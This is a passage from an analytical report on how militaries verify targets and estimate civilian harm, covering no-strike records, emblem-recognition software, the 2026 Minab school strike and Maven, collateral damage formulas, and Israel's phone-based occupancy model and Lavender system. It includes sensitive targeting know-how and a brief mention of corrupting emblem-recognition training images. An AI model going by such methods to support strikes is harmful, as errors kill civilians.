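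No-strike records need a different rule. When one expires, staff should check the site but leave its protection in place, because a hospital with an old record may still be treating patients. The 2015 instruction is less cautious when a protected building has become a military target. If the building shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, commands should work with the intelligence agencies to remove the no-strike record and leave only the target record. Analysts are supposed to keep the removed record under review, but if they are short of time and miss the building's return to civilian use, for example as a school, a search of the no-strike list will no longer find it.

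An expiry date on the embassy's record would have helped in Belgrade only if somebody had acted on it. The old record placed the embassy four miles from the target, so a search near the target would not have returned it, even with a warning attached. The software would have had to warn planners, before they attacked anywhere in the city, that they did not know where the Chinese embassy was.

### Recognising protective emblems

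Software that recognises a red cross, red crescent or red crystal in live video could protect a new field hospital or an ambulance even if no database lists it. Just Security's article on emblems argues that the Pentagon should test whether targeting software refrains from recommending a strike when one of these emblems is present, and should fail any system that does not. The Pentagon does not specifically require its algorithms to recognise aid workers. The article also proposes that the International Committee of the Red Cross help set standards for training such software.

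Many aid organisations use their own logos instead of the legally protected emblems, so the software would have to learn a large and changing set of logos. Aid convoys can also look military, because they may travel in formation, use armoured vehicles and carry a lot of radio equipment. Markings are sometimes invisible. The Israeli military said its drone crew could not see World Central Kitchen's logos in the dark.

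An enemy might corrupt the images used to train the software, or paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry, which the law of war prohibits. A person would then have to decide whether the red cross was genuine, and the lorry might escape in the meantime. Missing a genuine emblem is more serious if the crew treats the lack of an alert as permission to fire. Most civilian buildings have no emblem for the software to find.

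## The Minab school strike as a test of both arguments

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The US military's target database still described the building as part of a naval base. An analyst had noticed the change seven years earlier, but recorded it in a system with no link to that database. Supporters of automated checks can argue that better-connected software would have prevented the strike, while critics can argue that the military's newest software turned a false record into a recommended target.

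Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported on 11 March that the United States had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found it at fault. A US official told CNN that investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late September. *Pentagon Report on Deadly Minab School Strike Delayed*, from the partisan Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News, later relayed a Bloomberg report that officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. News outlets had reported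 no release by early December.

### How many people died and how many missiles struck

Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The Minab prosecutor later counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, though an earlier report in the same paper gave nearly 200. Tehran Times uses 168 for everyone killed, including teachers and relatives, so state media may have mistaken a total for a count of children.

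The accounts also differ on how many missiles hit the school. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, while Tehran Times reports at least three missiles. Satellite images described in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* show at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and one on the school. The images would be consistent with the Los Angeles Times report if the second missile landed in the school's grounds.

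### How the school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school and the base formed one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that the building work ended in 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Officials said the site operated openly as a school.

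In 2019 an intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times republished, that the tool was not linked to the official database and that nobody passed the information to commanders. Bloomberg also cites a New York Times report that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

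Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. If there were four independent reviews, each with an even chance of correcting the record, all four would fail only about 6 percent of the time. More likely, the reviewers all started from the same label, or they were asked a different question, such as whether the base was still in use. No published evidence yet supports either explanation.

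In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard was high on Central Command's list, according to officials involved in the investigation cited in the Los Angeles Times report. Staff fed the Minab record, which still classified the site as a Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had spent hours preparing such lists in earlier conflicts, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes.

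Citing press reports, Human Rights Watch (2026) says Central Command then created coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The command vetted targets before the operation, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the Minab site was among them, the vetting also failed to catch the error. After the staffing cuts, no civilian harm adviser reviewed the site.

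Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week, when children would be in class. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times report.

In May, however, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. Cooper has access to intelligence that reporters lack, but his command also carried out the strike. If he is right, the main question would be whether planners properly estimated civilian harm, rather than whether they mistook a school for a naval building. That estimate would still have required someone to know that the school was there.

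### The warnings commanders reportedly bypassed

On 7 July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, a claim that changes how the case bears on automated checks. CNN repeated the claim in a report of 16 July, which the American broadcaster KEYT also carried. Two sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

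Many other outlets ran the story without adding new sources. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* and The New Arab both attribute the central claim to CNN, which relied on three unnamed people. Counting each article as separate confirmation would repeat the mistake of circular reporting, in which one source appears to be several. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

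Two of these retellings give some details of how the warnings worked. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the warnings were part of the platform on which staff develop targets, and that they flagged information that needed verifying again. A Bulgarian article, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve a site with such a warning before it could join the strike list. If this is accurate, the software did what designers of automated checks usually want by detecting a possible problem and sending the decision to a person with authority.

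Aydogan also reports that analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, and had not updated every record when the war began. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. This order was reasonable because a missile launcher can move overnight, but it left fixed sites until last, although staff could have checked those long before the war.

A warning that a record is old is also easy to dismiss because it reveals so little about the building itself. Suppose 400 of the first 1,000 targets had old records, and four of those 400 were wrong. A commander would see 100 warnings for every real error. Reviewing all 400 for 30 minutes each would take 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 people. That is feasible before a planned war, provided the reviewers can use images the military already has. Collecting new evidence takes much longer, as the year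 spent on North Korea's records showed. A warning that a building appeared to be a school would be much rarer, and a commander would find it harder to approve the target without asking someone to check.

### What staff expected Maven to catch

In the Los Angeles Times report, officials involved in the investigation said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

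The officials' account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the targeting platform was already warning about old records, the staff were right that software would do this, and somebody overrode the warnings. But the databases may have held the warnings while Maven displayed the records without them. Or senior officers may have seen the warnings and approved the targets before the list reached other staff, who took the absence of a warning to mean the records were sound. Each possibility calls for a different fix, and determining which one occurred requires the system's logs or the unpublished report.

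In the Los Angeles Times report, a Palantir spokesperson denied that the company had to answer for the data in the system or find faults in the intelligence, and said no evidence showed that its software had failed. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality. They also said that users' understanding of tools such as Maven often comes to differ from what the contract provides.

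Palantir's reply is plausible. A program that receives a record marked "naval facility" and proposes the site as a naval target has followed its instructions. But if the company did not promise to find deficiencies and the staff thought Maven was finding them, nobody was checking for them at this stage. The command could have prevented this by giving each user a plain list of what the software did and did not check. It could also have planted a few false records in an exercise to see whether anyone caught them.

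After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again. According to a person familiar with the matter, they look for "factors that would disqualify a target" and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and they have already caught some anomalies. This unnamed person's account is the only evidence that the functions work. It doesn't give the number of anomalies, which could range from a mistyped coordinate to a second school. It would also help to know how many valid targets the functions flag and how many known errors they miss.

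The function's value in a case like Minab depends on which data it can read. If it read only the database record, it would find a consistent description of a naval facility. If it also read the images in the target folder, it might detect a play area. It could find the 2019 remark only if engineers had connected the function to the tool where the analyst wrote the remark.

### Which check would have caught the error

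Nobody has tested these checks on the Minab data, so it is uncertain whether one would have stopped the strike. The satellite images are the most reliable evidence because people outside the government have examined them.

| Check | Would it have flagged the school? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the no-strike list | Likely not | The same database still classified the building as military |
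| Comparison with a public map | Unknown | The result depends on whether the map labelled the school |
| New look at imagery | Likely | It is established that images showed the fence, the entrance and the pitch |
| Link to the 2019 remark | Likely | An analyst had reportedly recorded the changes |
| Civilian harm review | Unknown | Nobody has established whether it would have raised questions |
| Warning about the record's age | Likely, if CNN's sources are right | Commanders reportedly bypassed the warning |

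A no-strike search would have found the school only if the school had its own entry on the list. A separate, correct entry seems unlikely because no review had corrected the old classification, though nobody has published the list. At least six other strikes hit the military compound next door, and a search around each of those aimpoints should also have returned the school, so one missing entry could have produced seven false clearances.

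Google Earth showed the outdoor play area as early as 2017, according to Newswav. A program that compares written labels would not have analyzed the image. It would have needed the word "school" at the right place on the map, in a language it could process. A person who opened the public image would have had a better chance of recognizing the school, because the play area was visible even without a label.

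Newer imagery alone might not have exposed the error. The Los Angeles Times, citing The New York Times, reports that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. An image from early 2019 would already have shown the fence, the entrance and the soccer pitch, so the old image probably contained the evidence that the label was wrong. An automated comparison of images from 2019 and 2026 might not have triggered an alert, because the school was in both. A useful check would have compared the image with one from 2013 or with the database entry. Even then, a reviewer might have assumed that the soccer pitch was for sailors, although the analyst in 2019 apparently did not.

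Linking to the 2019 remark seems like the easiest fix, because a trained person had already done the difficult part. How well it would have worked depends on the remark's wording. A note that the building appeared to be a school would have been hard to misread, but a note about new walls might have looked like routine construction on a base. The flag would also have arrived in the same hurried weeks as the warnings about old records.

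The civilian harm review might have helped in two ways. An adviser who started by examining the town rather than the target folder could have found the school. Even an adviser who knew only that there was a school somewhere on the site could have recommended striking before dawn, when the classrooms would probably have been empty.

### What each position can claim

The 2019 remark supports the case for automation, because one person made the right observation and others failed to act on it for seven years. Connecting two systems and searching both is dull work that computers do well, and several human reviews had already failed. But the case assumes that someone will act on a warning. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had a correct automated warning and set it aside. A second warning would have helped only if it had been specific enough to stop them.

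For critics, the strike shows that one false entry can pass through every later stage. The nomination depended on that entry, and a search of the no-strike list in the same database would probably have agreed with it. Staff who thought that Maven looked for errors had less reason to look themselves. The strike therefore supports the objection to checks that reuse the nominating system's data. It is weaker evidence that two separate programs would share an error, because no published account establishes that a second program checked the school and cleared it. The error also did not originate in AI. A Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) republished attributes the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list, and such errors predate Maven by decades.

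People who want validation to use separate people and data can cite the analyst, who used imagery rather than the existing label and reached the right answer. But they also have to explain why people changed nothing in the later reviews. The analyst may have succeeded by looking at the site itself, while the later reviewers looked at its record, but that is a guess until investigators publish what the reviewers saw. The case also doesn't prove that a civilian harm team would have prevented the strike.

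Of the three positions, the evidence best supports the objection about shared data as the explanation for why the error lasted. Linking the databases is the best supported fix, because the remark and the images already existed. Independent reviewers might have added protection, but the case for them at Minab rests on what they could have done.

### Why one strike cannot give an error rate

If the school was the only wrong target among the roughly 1,000 that US forces struck on the first day, the observed error rate was about one in 1,000. But if errors occur independently, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one error in 40,000 targets to about one in 180. At 1,000 targets a day, that range is equivalent to anywhere from one wrong target every 40 days to five or six every day.

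The assumption of independence is doubtful here because many of the records were equally old. The count of one may also be too low. Journalists investigated Minab because so many children died there, while a missile that hit an empty depot might have attracted no attention. The UN investigators who examined the school strike also condemned another American attack from the same day, though it is unclear whether misidentification caused it.

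The case also doesn't show how well any check would perform on other targets. A search of analysts' remarks might catch Minab but miss 20 buildings that no analyst had remarked on. A map comparison might catch Minab but also flag 300 valid targets. Nobody can calculate how much protection a check gives, or how many hours of review it needs, without knowing how many errors it misses and how many valid targets it flags.

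DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, CNN reports. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered that review for Minab. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead.

CNN's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. Those commanders could have used the findings to search for the same error elsewhere, starting with fixed sites that had old records and newly built fences. Reviewers could then have counted how many had changed use, which would have given the first real estimate of how common the Minab error was.

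## Estimating civilian harm by computer

A collateral damage estimate forecasts casualties, so it can identify a dangerous attack that a search of the no-strike list would not stop, such as dropping a heavy bomb on a real rocket store beside a block of flats. By 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had authorised two computer programs to do part of this work. The calculations are simple enough for a pocket calculator, but finding out who is in the buildings is slow.

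The fullest public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction. Some details may have changed, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) now train analysts on a July 2024 edition. The five-day course includes 12 hours of practical exercises.

### Five levels of analysis

The analyst begins with a radius around the target, within which the risk to civilians is higher than the military accepts. If she finds no civilian building or gathering place inside it, the estimate is "low" and she can stop. If she finds one, she moves to the next level, where she describes the attack in more detail, which usually gives a smaller radius.

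The military keeps the actual radii on a secret network, so the ones below are invented. They apply to the warehouse in the port town, which has a school 120 metres away.

| Level | What the analyst specifies | Radius | Is the school inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon | 900 m | Yes |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon with a single warhead | 400 m | Yes |
| 3 | One particular warhead | 200 m | Yes |
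| 4 | That warhead exploding inside the warehouse, and the school's type of construction | 70 m | No |
| 5 | The number of people in each affected building | – | Not needed |

The estimate for the warehouse is low at level 4, so the force may attack it with that warhead or one with a smaller radius, provided a delayed fuse makes the bomb explode inside the building. Nobody has estimated how many pupils are in the school, because analysts count people only at level 5. If the analyst had recorded a playing field within the level 3 radius, she would have had to continue to level 5, since people outdoors have no walls to protect them.

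A low estimate still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If ten people stood just outside it, each with close to a 10 percent risk, the attack would seriously wound about one of them on average. At level 4, the limit is less than 1 percent structural damage from the blast, because indoor injuries come mainly from collapsing walls and debris. The Joint Chiefs of Staff round the radii up, so the usual risk should be lower than these limits.

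Each radius also includes an allowance for missing the target:

total error = √(weapon error² + location error²)

If 90 percent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and 90 percent of coordinates are within 8 metres of the target's true position, the combined allowance for error is 10 metres. That covers a bomb that drifts or a slightly inaccurate measurement, but not coordinates for the wrong building, as in Belgrade, where the error was about 300 metres.

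### From a radius to a number of casualties

At level 5 the analyst measures the floor area of each affected building and estimates what share of it lies inside the radius. She then looks up how many people such a building normally holds by day, by night and during events such as religious holidays. The tables have separate entries for homes, schools, hospitals, warehouses and other kinds of building. Her formula for each building is

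casualties = (affected square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

A three-storey block of flats measuring 60 by 50 feet has 9,000 square feet of floor space. If half of it lies inside the radius, the affected area is 4,500 square feet. With invented densities of four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day, and a casualty factor of 0.25, the formula gives 4.5 casualties at night and about 1.1 by day, which the analyst rounds up to five and two.

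In the 2015 method, the rules of engagement set a cut-off for expected civilian casualties, and a more senior person must make the decision if the estimate exceeds it. If the cut-off is three, the daytime estimate for the flats counts as low, and the analyst adds the restriction "Day attack only". If part of the block lay in the inner half of the radius, the estimates would be 18 by night and five by day. Both exceed the cut-off, so the secretary of defense or the president would have to approve the attack, unless they had delegated that power.

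Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that commanders need the number or something like it to make them discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. A number can also make strikes easier to approve. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking Israeli officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Earlier limits in Gaza were often zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more.

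When an officer needs a senior commander's approval for strikes above a set number of expected civilian deaths, a low estimate also affects who reviews the attack. If the limit is 20 and the software estimates 12, the officer can approve the strike himself. If the correct estimate is 40, the software has missed 28 expected deaths, and the strike has not gone to a senior commander who might have questioned the estimate.

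### How one wrong occupancy figure changes the answer

A simpler formula shows which of the inputs matter most. Let n be the number of people in a building and p the probability that the attack kills each of them. The expected number of civilian deaths, D, is the sum over all the affected buildings:

D = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

A house next to the warehouse has four registered occupants, each with a 0.5 probability of dying in a strike, so the estimate for the house is 4 × 0.5 = 2 deaths. But 40 displaced people are sheltering there, so the correct estimate is 40 × 0.5 = 20. The first estimate is wrong only because the occupancy figure is wrong.

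| What the analyst changes | Occupants | Probability of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Uses better test data for the bomb | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Assumes the attack kills everyone in the house | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Counts the displaced people | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |

A probability can't exceed one, so correcting even the worst possible underestimate of the bomb's effect on this house would only double the result. The number of people inside has no such limit, so correcting an undercount could raise the result by much more. Engineers can improve their figures for a bomb by testing it on a range, but those tests can't show how many families moved into a house last night. More computing power therefore improves the estimate of the bomb's effect, which was already fairly good, rather than the count of people.

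An average also doesn't show how bad a single attack could be. If 40 people are in a house, 20 expected deaths could mean that the bomb would kill about half of them, or that it has an even chance of bringing down the building and killing all 40. Both attacks would pass a cut-off of 25 expected deaths.

### Why the estimate cannot test the target's label

The analyst has to confirm that someone has identified the target, but she is not responsible for identifying it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. So the mistake usually happens before the estimate begins.

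The target's label also determines whether the casualty estimate includes the people inside. If the building has both military and civilian uses, the analyst must go to level 5 and treat everyone inside as a civilian, unless there is more specific intelligence about the occupants. If the building is purely military, the casualty worksheet covers only the surrounding buildings and any known human shields inside the target.

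| How the record describes a building with 150 pupils inside | Occupants the analyst counts |
|---|---|
| School | 150, if the enemy also uses it; otherwise it belongs on the no-strike list |
| Shared military and civilian building | Up to 150 |
| Empty military store | 0 |

The estimate for the supposed store starts at zero because of the record, so a low result is not evidence that the record is right. If there are also no other buildings nearby and no risk of toxic fumes or flooding, the estimate is low at level 1, even if the record is wrong. This is the most permissive result available, and the force may then use almost any conventional weapon it has.

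The military has not published its estimate for the school in Minab. An analyst who followed the 2015 rules and accepted the description of the building as part of a naval base would have counted none of the children. She might still have noticed the soccer pitch while searching the images for nearby civilian buildings, but a program that took its outlines and labels from the database would not have needed to search the images.

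### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several limits of the method. It ignores passing cars and pedestrians whose presence analysts can't predict, and it assumes that weapons work as designed. It also leaves out secondary explosions, which could do more harm than the bomb itself at a warehouse full of rocket motors. Crews do not need an estimate for guns of up to 105 millimetres fired directly from aircraft, including those on the AC-130, the type of aircraft that attacked the hospital in Kunduz. When time is short, a ground controller or aircrew may give a spoken estimate instead, which the Joint Chiefs call a "degraded mode".

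Many of the incidents in the American records involve passers-by. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) examined 1,311 of the military's at least 2,866 reviews of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. In more than half of those, one or two civilians died after entering the target area when the weapon was already on its way.

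This share may be too high for air strikes in general, because reviewers can confirm the death of a motorist who drives into the camera's view much more easily than the deaths of a family hidden under a roof. Even so, at least 109 incidents were of a kind the formula excludes. Officials often described these deaths as unavoidable, but Khan argues that a wider camera view or another drone could have prevented many of them. Software that monitored the wider view could help if the crew could still divert the weapon.

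People may also die weeks after an attack because it cut off a service they relied on. InterAction's *Building the Evidence Base* (2020), a workshop report from an alliance of aid organisations, lists disease outbreaks, food shortages and interruptions to medical care, water supply and sanitation among the indirect effects of military operations. American analysts ask specialists to model toxic plumes and floods, and they add the expected casualties to the total. But the worksheet has no line for patients who die because a hospital has lost its electricity.

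These later deaths can outnumber the immediate ones. If an attack on a pumping station cuts off clean water for 20,000 people, and this causes one extra death per 10,000 people each month, six people will die within three months, whereas the estimate of immediate deaths might have been two. Later deaths are much harder to predict because they depend on how soon engineers can repair the pumps and whether aid agencies can bring water by lorry.

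### How American analysts missed people indoors

Khan's reporting also shows how staff arrived at estimates of no civilians. She visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted as credible and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. At 35 of the credible sites, she found the exact point of impact and spoke to survivors and witnesses.

Analysts sometimes recorded that no civilians were present when families were sleeping indoors during the day in Ramadan, sheltering from the summer heat, or gathered in one house for protection. According to an account of her work by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, planners also paid little attention to civilians whom Islamic State fighters had ordered to move. Planners could have predicted all of this behavior, but only if they knew something about local life.

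In July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar, and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where farmers and their families had gone for safety at night, and had killed more than 120 villagers. The American tables use the highest normal occupancy for each type of building, so in peacetime they should usually overestimate the number of people inside. But a village house sheltering several families could hold far more people than the normal maximum.

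Drone video shows few of the people under roofs, trees or market awnings, and some crews recorded only a few seconds before they attacked. Suppose a house has a 50 percent chance of being occupied, and a short video would reveal the occupants 40 percent of the time. If the video shows nobody, there is still a 37.5 percent chance that people are inside, but a program that treats "nobody seen" as "nobody there" would set that chance to zero.

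Khan's sample can't provide an error rate for all American estimates. It contains only strikes that led to a report of civilian casualties, so it omits the strikes in which analysts correctly expected no civilian deaths. The military also wrongly dismissed some of the casualty reports.

### Phone activity as a count of people in Gaza

Phones seem to offer a way to count people under roofs. Kingsley and other New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 Israeli soldiers and officials, 17 of whom described a model based on phone activity. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It estimated how many phones were working in each, compared phone and Wi-Fi use with levels before the war, and calculated what share of residents remained. Officers then usually assumed that people had left a particular building at the same rate as the surrounding sector:

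people in the building = residents before the war × share of the sector's residents remaining

If 40 people lived in a building before the war and a quarter of the sector's residents remain, the estimate is ten people. The calculation takes almost no time, so a force can do it for every target.

Even a perfect count for the sector can give the wrong estimate for a building. For example, a sector might have ten buildings that each had 40 residents. If 100 of the 400 people remain and have gathered in two of the buildings for safety, those two hold 50 people each and the other eight are empty, but the model assigns ten people to every building. If the probability of death is 0.5, the model predicts five deaths in an occupied building, when the correct prediction is 25. Five is within the limit of 20 that mid-ranking officers could approve, but 25 is above it.

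Choosing targets by where militants are staying makes the problem worse. A force that follows a man to his home knows that the building is not empty, and if he has stayed, his family and neighbours are more likely to have stayed too. An average occupancy that includes nearby abandoned buildings will therefore tend to be too low for the buildings the force attacks.

Gaza often lacked electricity or a working network, so people who could not charge or connect their phones would appear in the phone data to have left. If half of the remaining phones were off, the estimate for the building would fall from ten people to five. Phone locations were also inexact, so a phone that seemed to be in one neighbourhood could be in the next.

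Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between an assessment and the strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. According to an official familiar with the attack, the money changer had already left, and the strike killed two women.

The Israeli military had better methods. Officers sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or traced the phones of the building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. Checking 200 targets a day at one hour each would require 25 people working eight-hour shifts. Seven officials and soldiers said staff often lacked the time or resources for this, particularly for low-ranking militants.

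Most of these sources were anonymous, and the Times did not publish an error rate for the model. But two senior American officials said that officers from the US Joint Special Operations Command had also criticized the model, repeatedly warning the Israelis from November 2023 that its results were dangerously inaccurate. Internal Israeli assessments show that air force analysts asked colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians. In a statement to the newspaper, the Israeli military did not answer the questions about the model but said that its methods were lawful.

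### Comparing estimates with what happened

A command could measure the accuracy of its estimates by recording each one and comparing it with the number of civilians the attack killed. According to a 2018 study covered by Defense Daily, the United States had never calibrated its method with real-world casualty data. The study's argument could appeal to officers as well as aid groups, because correcting any overestimates would allow attacks that commanders now reject for no good reason, and correcting any underestimates would save lives.

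The Pentagon told Defense Daily that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Both accounts could be true, because staff may have good data on how far fragments fly and how buildings collapse but poor data on how many people are inside.

The count after an attack can also repeat the mistake in the estimate. Khan found that American reviewers often dismissed reports of civilian deaths because the video showed no bodies in the rubble, and the records show interviews with survivors or witnesses in only two cases. If the same camera misses a family both before and after the attack, the file will show no civilian deaths predicted and none counted. In Israel, 11 officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed when it reviewed attacks, so it had little chance to learn how well its model worked.

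Even an accurate count of deaths would need careful use, because the errors in the predictions may be concentrated in a few strikes. Suppose analysts predicted 100 deaths in total from 200 strikes, and investigators on the ground found that 300 people died. Suppose also that 240 of those deaths happened in ten attacks on homes that staff had wrongly classed as military, each with a prediction of zero. The other 190 attacks killed 60 people, fewer than the 100 predicted. Tripling all future estimates to match the total would make them worse for ordinary targets and leave the estimates for wrongly classed homes at zero.

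### Counting people before reading the label

An analyst who identifies a building before she opens its target folder could also estimate from recent imagery or phone activity how many people use it. Software could then compare her estimate with what the database entry suggests. If the entry described an empty naval store but she estimated that 150 people were inside every weekday morning, the software would flag it. The flag could not show whether they were pupils or sailors, but it would give an analyst a reason to find out.

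Phone data might badly undercount the people in a school, because few young children carry phones. A school with 150 pupils and 14 teachers might look like a building with 14 people in it. Israel also controls Gaza's telephone networks, and a force without that kind of access would have less data. Images taken at the start of the school day or during a break would probably be more useful.

The count would have to cover the target itself as well as its neighbours, so software that only filled in the 2015 worksheet faster would not be enough.

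## Israeli tools described as cross-referencing databases

The Israeli military used phone data in Gaza to estimate how many civilians were in a building. Six of its intelligence officers said it also used data about people's phones and contacts to pick out suspected militants. They said a program called Lavender scored people, and that reviewers might spend about 20 seconds on each person. The military says Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that an analyst must verify every target.

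### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and compares existing intelligence on members of armed groups in Gaza. The IDF's explanation of its targeting software, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, states that a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. It also states that an entry in Lavender can't by itself justify treating someone as a target. Commanders decide whether to attack, and they must weigh the expected military gain and civilian harm of each strike.

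The IDF also argues that the tools reduce mistakes. They give analysts faster access to intelligence that has already been gathered, assessed and categorised, and that they could have found themselves. This is plausible, since an analyst who has to search six separate systems might never find out that a suspect's phone has changed hands, which could be a reason to drop him as a target.

In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an unnamed Israeli military source described what happens after the analysts finish. A different intelligence officer verifies the data. Separate staff then plan the attack, and lawyers review both the plan and the intelligence. A commander can approve the strike, reject it or send it back, and may reconsider if new information arrives. If they all do their jobs, several of these people could stop a bad nomination after the analyst has made it.

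The military's denials in April 2024 went further. It said it used no artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In another statement that month, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it said that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database".

### The officers' account

The military was responding to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine published with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets.

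According to these officers, the developers trained Lavender on data about known militants. The software then scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024) summarised the investigation the next day and noted that +972 had also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian.

The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. These were potential targets, and the army may have attacked far fewer. The officers also said the army let staff adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, just to make sure the target was male.

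Abraham had described a similar review three months earlier, in an interview reported in CNN Arabic's *صحفي إسرائيلي يكشف لـCNN حقائق صادمة عن عمليات الاستهداف في غزة* (2024). There, a man who had operated the targeting software said he spent 20 seconds per target in some weeks, when pressure to produce more targets was heavy. If the software picked a woman, he knew it had made a mistake, because it was not supposed to pick women. The 20-second figure may therefore come from one officer describing his busiest weeks, and is not an average for the whole army.

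Reviewing all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, it would take 18,500 hours, or a month's work for 77 people on eight-hour shifts with no days off. That is a large commitment, but Israel's targeting directorate has hundreds of soldiers and analysts, according to RUSI, a British defence research institute. If the reviews were as short as the officers say, a staff shortage may not fully explain why.

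At least one senior officer had wanted faster approval. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, proposed a machine to relieve a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Abraham later identified him as the author. The book gives his own view and doesn't show that the army adopted it as policy.

### Where the 10 percent error rate came from

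Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff judged that about 90 percent had links to Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody has independently audited the figure.

A sample of that size is large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the usual margin of error would put the rate for the whole list between about 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 of the 37,000. The larger uncertainties are what the staff counted as an error and how they looked for one.

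Belonging to Hamas does not always make someone a lawful target. Hamas also ran Gaza's civil government, so a reviewer might record a ministry clerk as correctly linked to Hamas even though the army had no right to attack him. The officers told Abraham that Lavender occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none. If reviewers counted every link to Hamas as a success, they would include some of these people.

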